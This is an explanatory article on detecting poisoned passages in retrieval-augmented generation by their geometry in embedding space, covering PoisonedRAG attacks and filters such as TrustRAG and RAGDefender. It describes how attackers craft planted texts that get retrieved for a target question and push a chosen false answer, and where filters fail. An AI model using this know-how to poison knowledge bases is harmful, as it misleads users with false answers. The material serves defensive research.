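# Detecting Poisoned Passages by Their Position in Embedding Space

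## What is a poisoned passage, and what can a filter see of it?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using passages that a search component fetches from a database, rather than relying on its training alone. The database might hold Wikipedia, news articles or a company's internal documents. Its owner can change the system's answers by changing its contents, and so can an outsider who manages to add text to it. A poisoned passage is text that an attacker plants in the database so that the system fetches it for a chosen question and gives a chosen wrong answer.

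Some defenses have a language model inspect each retrieved passage, which adds computation to every query, as Kim, Lee and Koo point out in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025). Geometric defenses need less computation because the search component already represents every passage as a point in a space of several hundred dimensions, and a filter can look for suspicious arrangements of these points.

### From a question to an answer

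Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the technique in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split a 2018 copy of English Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. A neural network called an encoder then gave each passage an embedding, which is a list of numbers, or vector, chosen so that texts with similar meanings have nearby vectors. These embeddings are computed before any user asks a question. When a question comes in, an encoder turns it into a vector too, and the retriever returns the k passages whose vectors match it best, known as the top k. In the systems that later attack papers test, those k passages go into the language model's prompt with the question and an instruction to answer from them.

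The retriever in that first system came from *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) and uses vectors with 768 entries. Karpukhin and colleagues illustrate why embeddings are useful with the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" The useful passage is about an actor who portrayed "the villain Sauron". A keyword search has trouble matching the question to that passage, but an encoder can place "bad guy" near "villain".

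Lewis and colleagues considered it an advantage that an operator can update the system's knowledge by swapping the database, without retraining, and the attack exploits this property.

### Measuring how close two texts are

The dot product of two vectors u and v with the same number of entries, written u·v, is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The norm of u, written ‖u‖, is its length, the square root of u·u. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their norms. It equals the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are at a right angle. Euclidean distance, ‖u − v‖, is the straight-line distance between the points u and v.

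The vectors u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3) have a dot product of 24 and norms of 5, so their cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling v to (8, 6) raises the dot product to 48 but leaves the cosine at 0.96. Lengthening a vector can therefore raise its rank in a retriever that uses dot product, but not in one that uses cosine.

For vectors of length 1, distance and cosine carry the same information. Multiplying out the squared distance gives

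‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2(u·v)

and when both norms are 1 the dot product is the cosine, so

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v).

Shrinking the two example vectors to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Their squared distance is 0.08, which equals 2 − 2 × 0.96.

The identity is useful because papers switch between the two measures, sometimes within one method. Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, treat two passages as near-duplicates when their cosine similarity reaches 0.98, a distance of 0.2. They also report that honest passages retrieved for the same question are 0.877 apart on average, a cosine of about 0.62, so passages on one topic can still be fairly far apart.

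### PoisonedRAG, the standard test case

Most geometric filters are tested against the same attack, *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024; presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2025). For the attack to work, the retriever must rank a planted text in the top k for the target question, and the language model must give the false answer when given the text. The attack creates a separate part for each condition and joins them, so one part gets the text retrieved and the other carries the false answer. If the target question is who runs OpenAI and the false answer is Tim Cook, the second part is a short invented news item about his appointment.

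Their experiments support this division of labor on some sets of questions but not all. On one set, a planted text that consisted of only the question always reached the top five but produced the false answer only 3% of the time. When the planted texts contained only the false-answer part, about half of them were retrieved, and the attack succeeded on 69% of questions. With both parts joined, it succeeded on 97%. On another set, however, the false-answer part alone succeeded every time. A filter therefore cannot rely on finding odd text that the attacker added to get the passage retrieved, because a false statement on the right topic is sometimes enough.

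Attackers usually plant five texts per question in a system that retrieves five passages. If all five are retrieved, the model receives nothing else. The attack succeeds less often when most of the retrieved passages are genuine, but on one question set, five planted texts among fifty retrieved passages still produced the false answer for 41% of questions. Attackers therefore have a reason to plant several texts that agree with each other, and many filters look for that agreement.

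Zou and colleagues also tested simpler defenses. Deleting exact duplicates did not help, because a language model had written the false-answer part of each text separately and no two texts were identical. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text, did not distinguish the planted texts from clean ones either, because most of their wording is fluent. Checking general answer quality is also unlikely to reveal the attack, since the planted texts changed at most 0.4% of answers across 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted.

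Attackers may or may not have access to the retriever. In both cases, Zou and colleagues assume that the attacker can neither read the database nor query the language model behind the system. A white-box attacker has the retriever's weights, and can therefore compute how close a draft is to the question and reword it to bring it closer. A black-box attacker can neither inspect nor query the retriever, so they use the question's own wording as the retrieval part, reasoning that nothing resembles a question more than the question itself. White-box access is a realistic assumption when a system uses a public retriever, as Nvidia's ChatRTX does by default.

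The extra knowledge did not make white-box attacks more successful in the main experiments with Google's PaLM 2 model. They succeeded on 97%, 94% and 90% of questions across three question sets, compared with 97%, 99% and 91% for black-box attacks. The paper suggests that adjusting the wording damages the meaning slightly, and that repeating the question may itself help to mislead the model.

Both labels concern only the retriever. In an adaptive attack, the attacker also knows which filter is in place and designs the texts to evade it, which is a much harder test for a geometric defense. Papers also differ in what else they let the attacker access. For instance, *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) allows access to the database, the retriever and the weights of open language models.

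### What a geometric filter has to work with

A typical filter sits between the retriever and the language model. It takes the vectors of the query and the retrieved passages, and returns the list of passages to keep. The input doesn't indicate which answer is true, so the filter has to infer which passages are poisoned from the positions of the vectors. But an encoder built to capture topic will tend to put a passage that names Tim Cook as head of OpenAI close to one that names Sam Altman, because both concern the same company and the same job.

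The operator also does not know whether an attack has taken place. Kim and colleagues make this assumption explicit. It matters because, for most questions in most databases, no passage is poisoned and the filter should remove nothing.

The defender has the advantage of choosing the filter's encoder. Jiao and colleagues use their own encoder to compute new vectors for the retrieved passages, regardless of which retriever fetched them. A white-box attacker who fits a text to the retriever is therefore fitting it to a different embedding space from the one where the filter measures distances. Some filters also check for shared words rather than relying on geometry alone.

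A poisoned passage's vector can be detectable because it belongs to a tight cluster, has an unusual norm or lies in an odd position. Zhou and colleagues' defense relies on clusters. Five texts written to give the same false answer to one question have a lot in common, so their vectors tend to bunch more tightly than those of honest passages, which come from different writers with different purposes. This kind of filter needs at least a few poisoned passages among those it examines, since one point cannot form a cluster.

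Unusual norms come from a different attack, described in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2023), which builds texts that a retriever will return for a wide range of questions. For a given query, the dot-product score is proportional to the norm of the passage vector times the cosine of its angle to the query. No passage vector can point toward many different questions at once, so the remaining way to raise the score is to increase the norm, and the planted texts did have very large norms. PoisonedRAG targets a single question, where the angle can be small, so it depends less on a large norm. Ranking by cosine removes any advantage from a large norm, but Zou and colleagues found that their black-box PoisonedRAG attack did as well or slightly better under cosine, with success rates of 99%, 100% and 93%. A filter that first scales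 every vector to length 1, as cluster filters often do, also cannot detect unusual norms.

The remaining signals come from a passage's position in embedding space. A passage tailored to a question may lie closer to it than honest answers normally do, or it may lie far from the other passages retrieved for the same question. To detect either, the filter needs a measure of what is normal near the query, and a single poisoned passage can in principle be enough to trigger it.

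### Scoring a filter

A case that Jiao and colleagues print in full shows how the usual measures work and how widely their results can differ. The question is which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in, and the system retrieves ten passages. Five are poisoned and name Montgomery County, four are clean and name the correct county, Lehigh, and the last is an apartment listing. The filter groups the first nine together, removes them all and keeps the listing.

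The poison removal rate is the share of retrieved poisoned passages that the filter removes, here five of five, or 100%. The false removal rate is the share of benign passages that it removes, here four of five, or 80%. A benign passage is any retrieved passage that no attacker planted, even if it doesn't help answer the question, so the listing counts as benign.

The other two measures are based on the final answer. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of targeted questions for which the system gives the attacker's answer, and accuracy is the share for which it gives the right one. In the Macungie case, the filter removed all the supporting passages, but the model still answered "Lehigh County", presumably from its training. The case therefore counts as a failed attack and a correct answer, and three of the four measures look perfect.

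In a second case from the same paper, the question is what title a football statistics body gave Kasper Schmeichel's father in 1992. Five of the ten passages are again poisoned, and the filter removes only those five. Across both questions, the ASR is 0%, accuracy is 100%, the poison removal rate is 100%, and the false removal rate is 40%.

No single measure is enough to judge a defense. A system that refuses every question has an ASR of zero, so Zhou and colleagues define the aim of a defense as the lowest ASR that still keeps accuracy above a set minimum.

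ASR and accuracy also share a weakness, because researchers usually measure both by checking whether the target phrase appears anywhere in the model's output. A reply such as "Lehigh County, not Montgomery County" would count as both a correct answer and a successful attack. For one undefended system, Jiao and colleagues report an ASR of 87% and an accuracy of 23%, which add up to 110%, so at least a tenth of the replies must have contained both phrases. When Zou and colleagues read the answers themselves, their black-box ASR against GPT-4 dropped from 97% to 92%. The error is small compared with the effects that most papers report, but it is large enough to obscure a difference of a few points between two filters.

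### The question sets

Nearly all of this research uses the same three public collections of questions, each with its own database of passages. The sizes below are from Zou and colleagues.

| Question set | Source of the passages | Passages | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 2,681,468 | 3,452 |
| HotpotQA | Wikipedia | 5,233,329 | 7,405 |
| MS MARCO | Web pages found through Bing | 8,841,823 | 6,980 |

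Natural Questions consists of queries people typed into Google, such as who wrote the theme song for *Mission: Impossible*. HotpotQA has multi-hop questions, whose answers require combining facts from more than one passage. The Schmeichel question has this form because one passage identifies the father and another reports the vote. MS MARCO draws on the open web and is the least tidy of the three. Lewis and colleagues note that it includes questions like "What is the weather in Volcano, CA?", whose reference answer nobody could match without the pages that came with the question.

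Few experiments use the full question sets. Zou and colleagues drew 100 questions with short factual answers from each set and had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each question. Jiao and colleagues also sampled 100 per set. With a sample that small, a measured ASR of 10% is compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 18%.

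## Why do poisoned passages for one question lie close together?

Cluster filters depend on poisoned passages for one question being more alike than the benign passages retrieved with them. A shared way of generating the poisoned passages contributes a great deal to this similarity. Their common target explains much less, because two passages are guaranteed to lie close together only when both match the question almost perfectly. The usual explanation, however, is that the passages have to be alike because they all target the same question. Zhou and colleagues give both reasons: the shared generation method already makes the texts similar, and fitting them to the question then draws them into "even tighter clusters".

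### What closeness to the question guarantees

Let q, u and v be the vectors of a question and two passages, all of length 1, and let both passages have cosine c with the question. Each passage vector then has a part that points along q and a part at right angles to it:

u = c q + √(1 − c²) a

v = c q + √(1 − c²) b

The vectors a and b also have length 1, and they represent whatever the passages contain beyond their match with the question. Because both are at right angles to q, the dot product simplifies to

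u·v = c² + (1 − c²)(a·b).

The term a·b is itself a cosine, so it cannot fall below −1. Setting it to −1 gives the lowest possible cosine between the two passages:

cos(u, v) ≥ 2c² − 1.

*A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* (Schubert, 2021) derives the general form of the bound, which allows the two passages to have different cosines with the question, and describes the bound as tight.

The guarantee is somewhat stronger with more than two passages, because they cannot all lie on opposite sides of the question. For five vectors like a and b, the squared length of their sum is 5 plus 20 times their average pairwise cosine. This cannot be negative, so the average cosine is at least −1/4.

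| Cosine of each passage with the question | Lowest cosine between two passages | Lowest average cosine among five | Cosine if a and b are unrelated (a·b = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| 0.70 | −0.02 | 0.36 | 0.49 |

Even if two passages each have a cosine of 0.9 with the question, their cosine with each other can be as low as 0.62, which is about the average that Jiao and colleagues found for honest passages on one question. If each has a cosine of 0.8 with the question, their cosine with each other can be as low as 0.28, a distance of 1.2.

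To be retrieved, a poisoned passage only has to rank in the top k, so it needs to be slightly closer to the question than the honest passage it displaces, not a near-perfect match. The honest passages that remain in the top k are also close to the question, and nearly the same bound applies to them. Any clustering that results from closeness to the question is therefore largely shared by both groups.

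The bound also holds only within one embedding space. If the filter uses a different encoder from the retriever, passages that are close to the question in the retriever's space may not be close together in the filter's space.

### One answer, one model, one prompt

In the formula, everything else that the passages have in common raises a·b. Of these shared features, the attack needs only the false answer, since the texts work best when they agree. The others come from the way attackers usually produce the texts. An attacker who follows PoisonedRAG gives one language model the same prompt several times and plants the outputs.

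Poisoned passages for one question can be very repetitive. For the question about Kasper Schmeichel's father, all five poisoned passages that Jiao and colleagues print begin with "In 1992" and say that he was voted "World's Best Defender". Each is at a distance of 0.32 to 0.36 from its nearest neighbor, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.93 to 0.95. The other five passages roughly share a topic, but nobody wrote them to answer this question. They include biographies of the father and the son, a description of the award and a note about handball referees, and none is closer than 0.61 to any other passage.

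Research on repetition in language models helps separate the effect of the prompt from that of the model. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) sampled 50 answers per model to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as a request for a metaphor about time, using settings that allow a lot of random variation. Even so, one model's answers to the same request had an average cosine above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, with average cosines of 0.71 to 0.82, and two Qwen models returned the same nine-word motto. Randomly paired answers from the whole collection had cosines of only 0.1 to 0.2.

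However, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that random pairs are a weak baseline. Answers to the same request had a median cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, compared with 0.11 for answers to unrelated requests. When the requests differed, answers from the same model were barely more similar (0.111) than answers from two different models (0.109). Schaeffer and colleagues could not tell whether a model's style adds more similarity when the topic is the same, because they had no comparable human answers.

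This suggests that poisoned passages lie close together more because they share a prompt than because they share a model. An attacker's prompt is much narrower than a request for a metaphor, because it fixes both the question and the answer. The cosine values don't apply to the filters below, because both papers used an OpenAI encoder and each encoder has its own scale.

### Distances in 900 cases

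The most detailed measurements come from Jiao and colleagues (October 2026). They tested three attacks on 100 questions from each of the three question sets, 900 cases in total, with five poisoned passages per question. The attacks were POISONCRAFT, which builds every text from a fixed template, and the black-box and white-box versions of PoisonedRAG. The researchers measured distances with the filter's own encoder, bge-large-en-v1.5. The table gives the average distance within and between the two groups, and the share of questions for which all retrieved poisoned passages fell into one cluster.

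| Attack | Question set | Poisoned to poisoned | Benign to benign | Poisoned to benign | All in one cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | Natural Questions | 0.376 | 0.683 | 0.724 | 100% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | HotpotQA | 0.347 | 0.649 | 0.737 | 100% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | MS MARCO | 0.383 | 0.679 | 0.599 | 90% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | Natural Questions | 0.524 | 0.683 | 0.742 | 96% |
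| PoisonedRAG, white-box | HotpotQA | 0.490 | 0.649 | 0.762 | 94% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | MS MARCO | 0.521 | 0.679 | 0.628 | 82% |
| POISONCRAFT | Natural Questions | 0.264 | 0.683 | 0.783 | 100% |
| POISONCRAFT | HotpotQA | 0.220 | 0.649 | 0.806 | 100% |
| POISONCRAFT | MS MARCO | 0.237 | 0.679 | 0.724 | 100% |

Converted to cosines, the first row gives poisoned passages a cosine of about 0.93 with each other and 0.74 with benign passages, while benign passages have about 0.77 with each other. Closeness to the question would by itself give five passages an average cosine of 0.93 with each other only if each had a cosine of about 0.97 with the question. A passage that also has to contain a false story is unlikely to match a short question that closely.

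The benign distances in the table are well below the 0.877 that the same paper reports for its calibration questions. This may be partly because, when five of the top ten passages are poisoned, the other five are only the best-ranked benign ones, which may be more alike.

In 896 of the 900 cases, the poisoned passages were closer on average to each other than to the benign passages. This is a weak test because any two distinct groups would show the same pattern, and in seven of the nine rows the benign passages are also closer to each other than to the poisoned ones. The poisoned group is tighter than the benign group in every row, which is better evidence.

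GuardRAG's own clustering method, which sets a separate distance threshold for each question, put all the poisoned passages into a single cluster in 862 cases. A cluster that also contains honest passages, like the one in the Macungie case, still counts.

The differences between attacks support the explanation that poisoned passages cluster because they are written alike, rather than because they all lie close to the question. POISONCRAFT, which uses a fixed template, produces by far the tightest groups. The comparison between the two versions of PoisonedRAG is more useful, because the white-box attack starts from the black-box texts and rewords them to bring them closer to the question. If closeness to the question caused the clustering, this step should tighten the groups, but the average distance on Natural Questions grew from 0.376 to 0.524, and by a similar amount on the other two datasets.

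Part of that increase could come from the change of encoder, since words that help in the retriever's space may be noise in another. But *CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern when the detector and the retriever used the same encoder. Their method searches a whole database for groups of similar texts. Averaged over six databases, it missed 34.2% of the white-box texts and 5.7% of the black-box ones. They explain that the white-box attack fits each text to the question separately, without trying to keep the texts alike. In the black-box attack, every text contains the question, so they all share at least that wording.

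Zhou and colleagues predicted that clusters would be tighter after fitting. That prediction therefore fails for this attack, but their point about a shared generation process still holds. In their own experiments, they removed the question from the planted texts, and the texts still clustered.

In these figures, HotpotQA, the multi-hop set, has the tightest poisoned groups under all three attacks. This goes against Kim and colleagues' reasoning that planted texts for multi-hop questions should show some diversity, since attackers derive them from several different source passages.

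### Clustered, but not outliers

Most of the failures occurred on MS MARCO. The white-box attack on this dataset produced all four cases in which poisoned passages were not closer to each other than to benign ones. It also produced 18 of the 38 cases in which the poisoned passages were split between clusters, and the black-box attack on MS MARCO produced another 10.

Under the white-box attack, the poisoned passages here are about as close together as on Natural Questions, with an average distance of 0.521 compared with 0.524. But the benign passages are closer to them, at a distance of 0.628 instead of 0.742, so a clustering method has more trouble separating the two groups.

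Under the black-box attack, poisoned passages are even closer to benign ones, at a distance of 0.599, while benign passages are 0.679 from each other. A typical benign passage is therefore closer to the poisoned passages than to other benign ones. This can happen if the poisoned passages form a tight group near the middle of the more widely spread benign passages, just as the center of a circle is closer to the points on its rim than those points are, on average, to each other. A filter that removed the passages furthest from the rest would tend to remove benign passages first.

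In the Macungie example, many of the honest and poisoned passages differ little except in the county they name. When honest passages answer the question directly, a false answer in the same form will lie among them. On HotpotQA, honest passages often cover just one part of the question, so a text that answers the whole question lies apart from them. This plausibly explains the numbers, but Jiao and colleagues did not test it.

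These results also help resolve a disagreement with *GRADA* (2025), which describes a defense built on almost the opposite premise. In its account, benign passages strongly resemble each other, with an average similarity of 0.82, and poisoned ones are isolated because they imitate the question rather than other documents. The two premises are compatible on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, where poisoned passages lie further from benign ones than benign ones lie from each other. A lone poisoned passage would therefore look isolated, while five would lie close to one another. On MS MARCO, poisoned passages are not isolated from benign ones under either version of PoisonedRAG. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) also warns that poisoned passages lie so near the question that a simple classifier using only embeddings may confuse them with relevant benign ones.

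### How many passages make a cluster?

Jin and colleagues planted five black-box PoisonedRAG texts for each of 100 questions from Natural Questions and computed cosine similarities with the encoder of a retriever, Contriever-msmarco. Texts for the same question had consistently high similarities. Similarities for randomly chosen benign passages varied much more widely and roughly followed a bell curve.

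The random pairs make this comparison too easy, for the reason Schaeffer and colleagues give. Two random Wikipedia passages rarely share a topic, so almost any two texts about the same question would be more similar than they are. Jiao and colleagues use benign passages retrieved for the same question as the comparison. That test is harder to pass, and it is the one that matters for a filter that examines search results.

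The separation also depends on the encoder. Jin and colleagues' method missed 9.6% of the black-box texts on Natural Questions with the Contriever-msmarco encoder, but 92.6% of the same texts with ANCE. Tight clustering therefore depends on both the texts and the encoder, so a filter's designer cannot assume it will hold with a new encoder.

Zhou and colleagues used the SimCSE encoder to plot cosine similarities for pairs of clean texts, pairs of poisoned texts and mixed pairs. They likewise report that the poisoned texts are more alike than the clean ones. The poisoned texts also shared more wording with each other than with clean texts, as expected if they came from the same prompt.

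They then varied the number of poisoned passages from one to five and found that distinct clusters tended to appear only when there were more than two. A single poisoned passage was mixed in with the clean ones. The evidence for this threshold is thin because it comes from plots for one representative question. Flattening data into a plot can also mislead. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data, a two-dimensional view captured only 25% to 41% of the variation and made the answers look simpler than they were.

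Still, a threshold of about three makes sense. Two poisoned passages form only one close pair, and honest passages form close pairs too. In the Macungie case, the closest pair was two honest passages, 0.311 apart, that both described the town as the second-oldest borough in its county. The closest poisoned pair was 0.348 apart. A third passage close to both members of a pair is less likely to be a coincidence, and GuardRAG and CleanBase both remove a group only if it has at least three passages.

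## How do filters split search results into a suspect group and a clean one?

Clustering methods such as K-means will split almost any set of retrieved passages into two groups, so the harder step is deciding whether either group is poisoned. TrustRAG, by Zhou and colleagues, checks how similar the passages within each group are, and can remove one group, both or neither. RAGDefender, by Kim and colleagues, estimates how many passages are poisoned and then removes that many.

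### K-means with two groups

K-means divides points into a chosen number of groups so that each point lies close to the center of its own group. To form two groups, it picks two starting centers, such as two of the passages, and assigns every passage to the nearer one. It then moves each center to the average position of its passages and reassigns the passages, repeating both steps until no passage changes groups.

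The aim is to minimize W, the sum of the squared distances from the passages to their group's center. The result can depend on the starting centers, so programs usually try several sets of them and keep the division with the smallest W.

Suppose a retriever returns three poisoned passages, A, B and C, and two benign ones, D and E. The cosine similarity is 0.92 for A and B, 0.90 for A and C, and 0.91 for B and C. D and E have a cosine of 0.60 with each other and 0.55 with each poisoned passage. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine, which gives 0.16, 0.20 and 0.18 for the poisoned pairs, 0.80 for D and E, and 0.90 for every mixed pair. A group of n passages contributes to W the sum of the squared distances between all its pairs, divided by n.

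| Division | Calculation | W |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D, E | 0.54/3 + 0.80/2 | 0.58 |
| A, B, C, D and E | 3.24/4 + 0 | 0.81 |
| A, B and C, D, E | 0.16/2 + 2.60/3 | 0.95 |

K-means chooses the first division, which separates the poisoned passages from the benign ones, but only because D and E are somewhat alike. If their cosine were 0.30 instead of 0.60, W would be 0.88 for the first division and still 0.81 for the second. K-means would put D with the poisoned passages and leave E on its own. Two benign passages about different aspects of a question can therefore cause k-means to group passages wrongly, even when the poisoned passages are tightly clustered.

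K-means divides five passages into two groups even when all five are honest or all five are poisoned, so a filter needs a further test before it removes anything. Zhou and colleagues decided against using more than two groups because extra groups would split the honest passages arbitrarily and require more rules to merge them again.

### TrustRAG's two similarity checks

TrustRAG computes new vectors for the retrieved passages, by default with the SimCSE encoder, and groups them with K-means. It then checks similarity within the groups using cosine similarity, with a threshold of 0.85, and ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording, with a threshold of 0.25.

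ROUGE-L depends on the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If L is the length of that sequence and |X| and |Y| are the lengths of the texts, then

R = L/|X|, P = L/|Y|

ROUGE-L = (1 + β²)RP / (R + β²P).

The number β sets the balance between R and P. When β is 1, the formula simplifies to 2L/(|X| + |Y|). For example, "Tim Cook has led OpenAI since 2024" has seven words and "Tim Cook became head of OpenAI in 2024" has eight. They share the four words "Tim," "Cook," "OpenAI" and "2024" in the same order, so L is 4 and the score is 8/15, or 0.53.

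Zhou and colleagues added this check to protect clean passages. If one poisoned passage ends up in a group of clean ones, the passages share few words, so the filter keeps them all and leaves the poisoned one to TrustRAG's second stage, in which the language model compares the passages with its own knowledge.

### Results with two to five poisoned passages

The main tests of the clustering stage use PoisonedRAG and a system that retrieves five passages. A poisoning rate of 80% means the attacker plants four texts for a question, which leaves room for one benign passage if the retriever returns all four.

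Zhou and colleagues measure detection with an F1 score, which combines the poison removal rate with precision, the share of removed passages that were poisoned. F1 is twice the product of the two rates divided by their sum, so it is high only when both are high. The table shows F1 with the BGE encoder and ASR with Llama 3.1-8B, both on Natural Questions. The last column gives results for the clustering stage alone.

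| Poisoning rate | F1 | F1 without word check | ASR, no defense | ASR, clustering stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98.1 | 93.8 | 98% | 6% |
| 80% | 90.8 | 85.0 | 98% | 19% |
| 60% | 96.9 | 86.7 | 97% | 3% |
| 40% | 89.5 | 79.9 | 93% | 2% |

Clustering therefore stops most attacks that use at least two poisoned passages. It fails against a single one, which a later section covers.

The word check matters most when the results are mixed. At a poisoning rate of 60% with BGE, dropping it lowers F1 by 10 points and raises the false removal rate from 7% to 17%. With SimCSE, F1 falls by 22 points and the false removal rate rises from 8.5% to 31%. With BERT, a general-purpose encoder, F1 at a poisoning rate of 100% falls from 97.2 to 52.0. The claim that TrustRAG works with any of these three encoders therefore holds only with the word check, which uses the passages' words rather than their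 positions in embedding space.

The exact thresholds matter less. When Zhou and colleagues tried cosine thresholds from 0.80 to 0.90 and ROUGE-L thresholds from 0.20 to 0.30, F1 varied by at most 1.3%.

Accuracy recovers less fully than one would expect from the ASR figures. With the clustering stage alone, Llama 3.1-8B answered 67%, 51%, 56% and 62% of the questions correctly as the poisoning rate fell from 100% to 40%. Without a defense, it never exceeded 4%. But the model answered 70% correctly with no retrieval, so it would have done better without the database. At a poisoning rate of 100%, a perfect filter leaves no passages, and the model can only answer from memory. HotpotQA is a better test of whether filtering preserves useful passages, because the model scored only 38% there without retrieval and 71% with a clean database. With three of the five passages poisoned, the filtered system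 scored 72%.

### What rule would produce these results?

The paper gives both thresholds but not the rule that combines them, and a later workshop version does not give it either. The simplest rule that fits the description has three steps:

1. Divide the passages into two groups with K-means.
2. For each group, compute the average cosine similarity and the average ROUGE-L score over all pairs of passages.
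3. Remove the group if both averages exceed their thresholds.

The F1 scores are evidence that this rule can remove both groups. When all five passages are poisoned, K-means still splits them, so a filter that removed only one group could catch at most four, which limits its F1 to 88.9. TrustRAG scored 98.1.

However, the rule as written cannot be complete. It allows the word check only to prevent removals, so adding the check could never increase the number of poisoned passages removed. But at a poisoning rate of 60%, the published F1 scores and false removal rates imply that the filter with BGE removed about 85% of poisoned passages without the check and 98% with it. The check must therefore sometimes change which group the filter removes.

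It is also unclear how TrustRAG applies the cosine threshold. Zhou and colleagues write that, without the word check, the filter removes the group with the higher similarity, but they do not say whether that group must also reach 0.85. This version discarded about half of the passages even when none was poisoned, so it probably removed the more similar group regardless of the threshold. The threshold may then affect only whether the filter removes the other group too. Anyone who rebuilds TrustRAG from the paper has to guess at these details, and the guesses could affect the results.

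### The weaker result at 80%

Oddly, the attack succeeds more often with four poisoned passages than with five. Zhou and colleagues tested three language models on three question sets. In all nine combinations, the ASR with the clustering stage alone was higher at a poisoning rate of 80% than at any other rate tested from 40% to 100%. It ranged from 11% to 19% at 80% poisoning and from 2% to 7% at 60%. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

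K-means should easily split four similar passages and one different passage into two groups. The next step may be harder, because the benign passage is alone in its group, which leaves no internal similarity to compare with a threshold. The program needs a special rule for single-passage groups, and a poor rule could make it remove the wrong group.

Choosing the wrong group can explain only part of the problem. On Natural Questions with BGE, the filter kept the lone benign passage 92% of the time, but judging by the F1 score, about 15% of the poisoned passages survived. Even if the filter chose the wrong group every time it removed the benign passage, those errors would account for only about half of the surviving poisoned passages. In the other cases, it must have left poisoned passages in place without removing the benign one.

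The same number of filter errors should also cause more wrong answers at this rate, because the poisoned passages that survive compete with at most one benign passage, compared with two at a rate of 60% and three at 40%.

Word overlap is a crude test of a group's content. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) instead combines clustering with a filter that extracts the entities, relations and intent from the question and the passages, and scores each passage's relevance. The paper's stated reason is that existing defenses often filter too aggressively and lose useful information.

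### RAGDefender estimates a number first

RAGDefender first estimates how many passages are poisoned, then identifies which ones. Kim and colleagues chose this design because the initial grouping may put a poisoned passage with clean ones, which the second step can correct, and because the method needs no additional calls to a language model.

There are two ways to estimate the number, one for single-hop questions, which a single passage can answer, and one for multi-hop questions.

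The single-hop estimator uses hierarchical agglomerative clustering, which starts with every passage in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until only two remain. Kim and colleagues prefer it to K-means because K-means assumes round clusters and can have trouble when clusters differ in shape or size. In their tests on Natural Questions with four poisoned passages per benign one, the average ASR across six language models was 0.06 with agglomerative clustering, 0.16 with K-means, and 0.44 with DBSCAN, which groups passages by finding dense regions.

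The estimator then has to decide whether the larger or the smaller group is poisoned, and it uses keywords for this. It scores words by TF-IDF, a weight that increases when a word is frequent in a passage and decreases when many passages contain it. It selects the m words with the highest scores, with m set to 5, and counts the passages that contain more than half of them. If n is the number of passages, K is this count and s is the size of the smaller group, the estimate N is

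N = s, if K ≤ n/2

N = n − s, if K > n/2.

If most passages share the keywords, the method treats the larger group as poisoned, on the reasoning that poisoned passages for one question repeat the same important terms.

The paper's worked example uses the question "Where is the capital of France?" Four poisoned passages name Marseille, Strasbourg, Toulouse and Nice as the capital. The fifth passage is clean and calls Paris "the heart of France", and clustering separates it from the other four. With m set to 3, the keywords are "capital", "France" and "city". Each poisoned passage contains at least two of them, but the Paris passage contains only "France". K is 4, more than half of five, so the estimate is 5 − 1 = 4.

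The example is easier to filter than it may look because the honest passage doesn't include the fact that Paris is the capital. An honest passage with a direct answer would contain the same keywords as the poisoned passages and might be grouped with them.

The formula's estimate always lies between 1 and n − 1 because each group contains at least one passage. RAGDefender therefore removes at least one passage from every set of single-hop results and always leaves at least one. If all five retrieved passages are poisoned, as often happens with PoisonedRAG, at least one of them reaches the language model. TrustRAG can remove all five. Kim and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the retriever returns at least one benign passage.

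### Removing the passages in the closest pairs

Once it has an estimate N, RAGDefender calculates the cosine similarity of every pair of passages and selects the most similar pairs. The number of pairs it selects is

max(1, N(N − 1)/2),

which, for N of at least 2, is the number of pairs that N passages can form. Each passage i then receives a score

f(i) = Σ sign(cos(i, j)) · |cos(i, j)|ᵖ,

where the sum runs over the selected pairs that contain i. The exponent p is 2, so when all the cosines are positive, the score is the sum of their squares. The filter removes the N passages with the highest scores.

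If the estimate for the five passages in the K-means example is three, the filter selects the three most similar pairs, which are A and B, B and C, and A and C.

| Passage | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A (poisoned) | 0.92² + 0.90² | 1.66 |
| B (poisoned) | 0.92² + 0.91² | 1.67 |
| C (poisoned) | 0.90² + 0.91² | 1.64 |
| D (benign) | no selected pairs | 0 |
| E (benign) | no selected pairs | 0 |

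The filter removes A, B and C. There is a wide gap between the scores of the poisoned and benign passages, so small changes in similarity would not affect the outcome, but a wrong estimate of N would. If N were two, the filter would remove A and B but leave C. If N were four, it would also remove a benign passage.

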